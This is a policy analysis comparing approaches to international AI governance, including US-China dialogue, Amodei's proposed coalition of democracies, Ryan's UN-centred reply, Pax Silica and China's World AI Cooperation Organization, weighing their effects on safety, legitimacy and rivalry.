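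The ozone protocol is a partial counterexample. Governments adopted it before scientists had established the cause of the hole over Antarctica, but they already knew about the hole, and their main industries expected to find substitutes. The two understandings on human control of weapons were also preventive, but they required almost nothing of the signatories. Preventive agreements seem possible when they require little or when the danger is already visible, and the draft superintelligence treaty would require a lot.

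Scher and colleagues give a stronger reason not to wait. Chips are spreading and algorithms are improving, so each year of delay makes verification harder. If a system permanently escapes control, governments will have no chance to react. Leicht's approach suits that case much less well than it suits misuse and costly arms races, which give warning and leave governments able to respond.

In practice the two positions call for similar preparation. Leicht wants short, separable texts ready for leaders to adopt during a crisis, and better-informed officials in countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland and India. Scher and colleagues also want measures prepared in advance, and propose introducing theirs in stages. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a more modest proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary. They want the two countries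 to use the new dialogue to exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating commitments. They would leave out export controls and open-source policy, and send technical experts along with senior officials so that the talks do not stall as the Geneva talks did.

Such an exchange needs no common terms, so neither government could hold it back by demanding weaker ones. But it could not limit what either country builds. A shared definition of an AI incident would also be useful, because the channel announced in September cannot work reliably without one. The two governments could write that definition without reopening the dispute over chips.

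## Coalitions of allies and rival blocs: the arguments for and against

A treaty between the United States and China requires the two rivals to trust each other, while a coalition of allies avoids that problem by leaving one of them out. Supporters of coalitions argue that like-minded governments could also write strict safety rules sooner than the whole world could. Such groups are already forming. The United States has led one on AI supply chains since December 2025, and 29 states signed an agreement in July 2026 to found an AI organization in Shanghai that China had proposed. Neither group is known to require its members to test AI models.

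### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In June 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, set out a detailed plan for a coalition in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He starts by pointing out that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to pass a law. He wants the US government to require outside testing of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Testers would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

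Abroad, democracies would coordinate these policies and form a coalition. Its members would:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another, and together deny them to adversaries
- adopt compatible safety standards, and cooperate against terrorists and others who misuse AI
- spread the economic benefits, for example by harmonizing the approval of new medicines
- defend one another with AI, and against adversaries' AI
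- reject the use of AI for repression
- support one another's economies if AI destroys jobs.

The founders would be democracies with similar values. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally all of them would. Members would steadily increase the benefits of joining and the disadvantages of staying out, much as the ozone protocol did and as Nordhaus proposed for the climate. Each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei does not propose inspectors, a voting rule or a penalty for members that break their promises.

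Safety is only one of the coalition's purposes. Amodei compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, and he fears that AI could make dictatorships permanent. He wants the coalition to contain and outcompete any regimes that never join. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* criticized this part of the plan.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the plan. Denying chips to China would hold back the company's Chinese competitors, and compatible rules across many countries would cost it less than conflicting ones. Mandatory testing would also burden Anthropic less than companies that test less. But governments would gain the power to block its products, and Anthropic intends to spend substantial money supporting its testing bill. The claim that export controls have been a major cause of the American lead in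 AI deserves the most caution, because it helps Anthropic's business most directly. Amodei gives no evidence for it in the essay. Epoch AI's figures on computing power are consistent with the claim, but American companies also started early and had more money to spend.

The larger difficulty is the United States. A coalition that wants to control the chip supply and cover the leading developers needs the United States, which makes it pivotal in Underdal's terms, so the common rules can be only as strict as the US government accepts. Leaving out China removes one reluctant party, but the United States is also reluctant. The US government also decides what allies may share. In the same month as Amodei's essay, it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using the company's two most advanced models. The order covered the citizens of every democracy he hoped to recruit.

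### Ryan's reply

Jordan Ryan, a former UN assistant secretary-general, responded to Amodei on 13 June. He accepts Amodei's account of the danger and welcomes his support for binding rules, but objects to building them around a closed group. He argues that a weapon designed with AI, or a system that escaped control, would threaten people whichever side their government was on.

Ryan argues that a coalition would struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, including places their governments do not trust. States that have to comply also need a say in writing the rules. He points out that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak defenses against cyberattacks and hospitals with little spare capacity. Excluding them is particularly awkward for democracies, whose claim to make rules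 rests on letting people take part.

He proposes that, before the next major leap in capability, the UN General Assembly start a process on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed states playing a central role in writing standards for testing and reporting. A body with wider membership than any coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

The point about verification helps Amodei more than Ryan allows. The United States produces most frontier models, so a coalition that included it could inspect most of the places where the greatest risks now arise. It could not inspect China, which trails by about seven months on Epoch AI's index. The objection therefore applies mainly to one country today, but it will become stronger as more countries learn to build frontier models.

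Ryan also cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the international inspectors who check compliance with it, because rivals accepted both. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the treaty, and France and China did not join until 1992. In 1975 seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including both superpowers, began meeting to agree on common export rules. Their Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, and China joined in 2004. The precedent therefore supports starting with a small group that includes the main rivals, which neither a club of democracies nor a process open to every UN member would ensure.

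Ryan has the better argument on legitimacy, at least for rules meant to last, but such rules would be hard to agree on in time. The United States opposed even the members of a UN advisory panel, so it is unlikely to let a UN body restrict its companies' models. Amodei has since moved partway toward Ryan's position. In September he asked the Security Council for narrow agreements that every country could support.

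### Pax Silica

Pax Silica resembles the supply-chain part of Amodei's plan. Its founders in December 2025 were the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads it, called it an "economic security coalition" in remarks that the Hudson Institute published. The founders want to depend less on a few suppliers of minerals, chips and equipment, though their text does not name China.

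The *Pax Silica Declaration* contains no safety duty. Its signatories call "trustworthy systems" essential to their security and prosperity, but they do not promise to test models, report incidents or set risk limits, and the word "safety" does not appear. They list frontier models as part of a technology supply chain, alongside minerals, energy and transport. The closest they come to the chip sharing Amodei proposes is a promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology.

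ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), from a Washington think tank, reports 25 signatories to Pax Silica by August 2026, while Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The two figures match if Taiwan takes part without having signed, which is plausible because most governments do not recognize it as a state. The EU signed in its own right (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Canada and Mexico, which are closely tied to the American economy, are not members.

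In June 2026, 35 governments signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they support "pro-innovation regulation", meaning policies that advance technology and attract investment. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes this as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Amodei wants allies to regulate AI together, but the American-led coalition has so far leaned away from strict regulation.

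On 15 November, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists them as the seven founders, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed to work together to protect two kinds of asset: sensitive technologies, such as components and manufacturing knowledge, and critical infrastructure, such as ports and energy networks. They also proposed five working groups:

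1. pro-innovation policy frameworks
2. adoption of AI in important industries
3. cooperation on supply chains
4. "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
5. security and resilience.

The fifth group comes closest to AI safety. If it helps developers keep hackers from stealing a model, it will also keep them from running that model without its safeguards. But protecting a model from theft does not show whether its own developer can control it, and none of the groups is devoted to testing.

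The declaration also leaves much of its program undecided. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but public records do not show how much of this Congress has approved or the department has spent. The department also invited bids of up to $50 million for a "Silicon Highway", a cargo verification system that would begin in Panama and combine cryptographic checks on shipments with customs and shipping records. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract. A working system might help governments trace advanced chips, which any limit on AI computing power would require, so Pax Silica could have an unintended benefit for safety.

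Fewer governments also signed the initiative's more specific texts. The general statement on AI has 35 signatories, the founding declaration about 25 and the San Francisco text ten. Some of the gap is probably temporary, because 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026), an AI-generated news summary, mentions four further signatories expected that week, including the Netherlands and the European Commission. The Netherlands matters more than its size suggests because it is home to ASML. Taiwan, home to TSMC, is also not among the ten.

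### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025 and presented it as an open and multilateral alternative, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). The signing took place on 16 July 2026, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists 29 signatories as founding members. They include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela. Seven more states signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026): Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam.

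The Chinese ministry and CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) both describe the organization as an independent intergovernmental body with its seat in Shanghai. Its members aim to promote cooperation and global governance, and to develop AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Its stated aims therefore include safety, unlike those of Pax Silica. But the ministry describes no power to inspect laboratories, set binding standards or settle disputes, and does not say how members will vote or when the agreement takes effect.

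| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
|---|---|---|
| Leading state | United States | China |
| First text | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Membership | 7 at the start, about 25 by August 2026 | 29 at the start, 36 by the end of July 2026 |
| Form | Political declarations | Intergovernmental organization under a signed agreement |
| Notable models of 2025 from the founders | 56 of 89 | 30 of 89, all Chinese |
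| Known duty to test models or report incidents | None | None |

The founders of the two groups together account for 86 of the 89 notable models on Stanford HAI's list, but no member of either group can speak for both. Neither group has safety duties, and disagreement about the danger does not explain why. Nine of the ten San Francisco signatories, all but Qatar, endorsed the warning of catastrophic harm at Bletchley in 2023, as did Brazil, China and Indonesia. Both groups grew out of economic and diplomatic goals, and their leaders have not tried to use them to limit frontier AI.

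### Do coalitions act sooner?

Willing governments can agree on a text quickly, as the autumn calls showed, and Pax Silica more than tripled its membership in eight months. The speed advantage is smaller for permanent institutions. China took almost a year to go from proposal to signed agreement, about as long as all 193 UN members took to settle the terms of their panel and dialogue.

A coalition also shortens only the diplomacy. If its members want binding tests, each parliament still has to pass a law. Even the EU, which can outvote reluctant members, took nearly 32 months to agree on the AI Act. Amodei complains that Congress is slow, but his coalition would have no American rules to coordinate until Congress acted. Allies gain most from going ahead where ministers can act under existing powers, for example by licensing exports, running joint tests, sharing warnings and paying for research.

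### Will others copy the standard?

Supporters also expect outsiders to adopt a good standard once a coalition has shown that it works. The ozone protocol did spread, but trade limits and payments helped. Few governments have taken on similar duties when they had only an example to follow, as with the EU AI Act and the G7 code.

Countries can also copy a weak standard. Thirty-five governments endorsed pro-innovation regulation little more than six months after Pax Silica began, more than have signed either of the autumn safety calls. A coalition spreads its leading member's preferences, and belonging to an American-led group currently gives a government no reason to require safety tests. The best things to copy are tools that save other governments work, such as a tested method for evaluating a model or a standard form for reporting an incident. A country can adopt these without joining a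 coalition.

### Rewards for members

Amodei's answer to weak imitation is to reward membership. Chips are a strong reward because few places make them, and the Carnegie Endowment notes that Pax Silica offers trusted partners access to the whole range of American AI technology. The offer reverses the approach of a Biden-era rule that would have rationed chips by country, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. It does not yet come with a licensing requirement. A reward encourages safety only if countries have to be careful to earn it, and Pax Silica does not require this of its members.

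Competition between blocs makes it harder for a coalition to attach safety rules to the chips it offers. Suppose a country values the coalition's chips at 10 and the burden of the rules at 6, so it gains 4 by joining. If a rival bloc offers chips worth only 7 but with no rules, the country does better with the rival unless the coalition cuts the burden of its rules below 3. Competing blocs can therefore push down each other's standards, even if both would prefer careful members.

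For now China has few advanced chips to spare, so its rival offer is stronger in software. Its companies give away capable open-weight models, which a government can use without accepting anybody's rules. Carnegie observes that India already depends on some Chinese technology, the United Arab Emirates works with China on AI, and middle powers also want their own systems. American chips give the coalition more bargaining power today than they will once such alternatives improve, which is an argument for attaching safety conditions early.

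### Activity that moves outside

Strict rules in one group of countries may push dangerous work into others. Training a frontier model is harder to move than most activities because it needs tens of thousands of scarce chips, a lot of electricity and experts who are in short supply. A coalition that includes the United States and controls chip exports could stop most of this work from moving to countries outside it. Companies might still move to a member with looser rules. Amodei asks for compatible standards, not identical ones, so rules could differ between members, and some members will care more about attracting data centers than about strict inspections.

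Misuse shifts more easily to models from countries outside the coalition. Denying chips to one of those countries may slow its next open-weight model, but it does not affect copies of earlier models that people have already downloaded.

Competition creates a subtler kind of leakage. If members slow down to take precautions, outsiders catch up, and the share of development under the coalition's rules falls. Suppose members start seven months ahead, precautions set them back one month in every six, and both sides otherwise advance equally fast. Their lead would last three and a half years. Amodei hopes that chip controls will lengthen the lead and so give careful developers time. This is the strongest safety argument for his coalition, but it depends on members using the lead to take precautions rather than to build more capable systems as fast as possible.

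### Does a coalition harden rivalry?

China objects to exclusive groups in general. On 16 November, the day after the San Francisco signing, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and said that nobody should divide countries by ideology or form closed circles, according to 金融界. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accused them of blockading the AI supply chain. The complaint is partly self-interested, because China wants the chips. China also leads a group of its own without the United States, but the Shanghai agreement, as its sponsors describe it, does not deny anything to outsiders.

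China proposed its organization more than four months before Pax Silica began, and American limits on chip exports are older than both, so the dates do not suggest that one bloc simply provoked the other. The San Francisco text also did not stop the two governments from talking, since Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen four days later.

The Cold War gives some support to both sides. NATO and the Warsaw Pact did not prevent the Partial Test Ban Treaty or the later limits on missiles, so rival alliances can coexist with agreements between their leaders. But the first limits on long-range missiles came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up with the United States, whereas Amodei wants democracies to keep a lasting lead. A government kept behind by that plan would have reason to treat inspectors as spies and to reject any limit that froze its disadvantage. A coalition that hopes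 for a treaty with China would need to say in advance which restrictions it would lift and what evidence of safety it would require in return. Neither Amodei nor the Pax Silica governments have done so.

### States that bear the risk without a vote

Ryan's complaint about exclusion applies to any small group, and it extends to people whose land or labor a coalition needs. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that tens of thousands of Filipinos protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub about the size of 3,000 football fields.

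Defenders of coalitions can reply that outsiders still benefit when the leading developers become more careful. This is a fair reply for rules that bind only members and their companies, but it fails when members expect outsiders to enforce something, such as a ban on certain uses of open-weight models, or when the coalition's measures deprive outsiders of access to technology.

Members could reduce the unfairness without giving every state a veto. They could warn any country at risk from a serious incident, help poorer countries strengthen their hospitals and computer networks, and publish draft standards for comment. Most of these steps would also benefit members, because an epidemic or computer worm that starts abroad could reach them too.

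### Too many bodies

A government can now take part in the AI summits, the UN Dialogue, the G7's Friends Group, the European treaty, one or both of the autumn calls, and one of the rival blocs. Small ministries must send the same few officials to most of them. Companies may face several definitions of an incident. A government can also point to its membership of an undemanding group when asked to do more.

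Overlap also has advantages. When one forum gets stuck, work can continue in another, as Canada showed when it moved negotiations on landmines out of the UN weapons talks. Viet Nam belongs to the G7's Friends Group and has signed the Shanghai agreement, so some countries can carry ideas between camps.

Belonging to two coalitions becomes a problem when their aims conflict. Britain and Japan are both on the Dutch list of Paris Call signatories, and both signed in San Francisco six days later. They have promised to help build a common framework for evaluating frontier models with the Paris signatories, and to work on pro-innovation policy with the San Francisco signatories. The two promises are compatible if the tests are quick and predictable. But the United States belongs only to the San Francisco group, and when the promises conflict, British and Japanese ministers will have to decide whether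 to offend the ally that supplies their chips.

Smaller groups for single problems would avoid part of this conflict, because each could have the members its task requires. Controls on the most advanced chips need the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Common tests need institutes with skilled staff and companies willing to give them access. Warnings about a system that has escaped control would have to reach China from the first day, regardless of the dispute over chips. If a government tied all three tasks to membership of one bloc, China's access to those warnings would depend on the outcome of that dispute.
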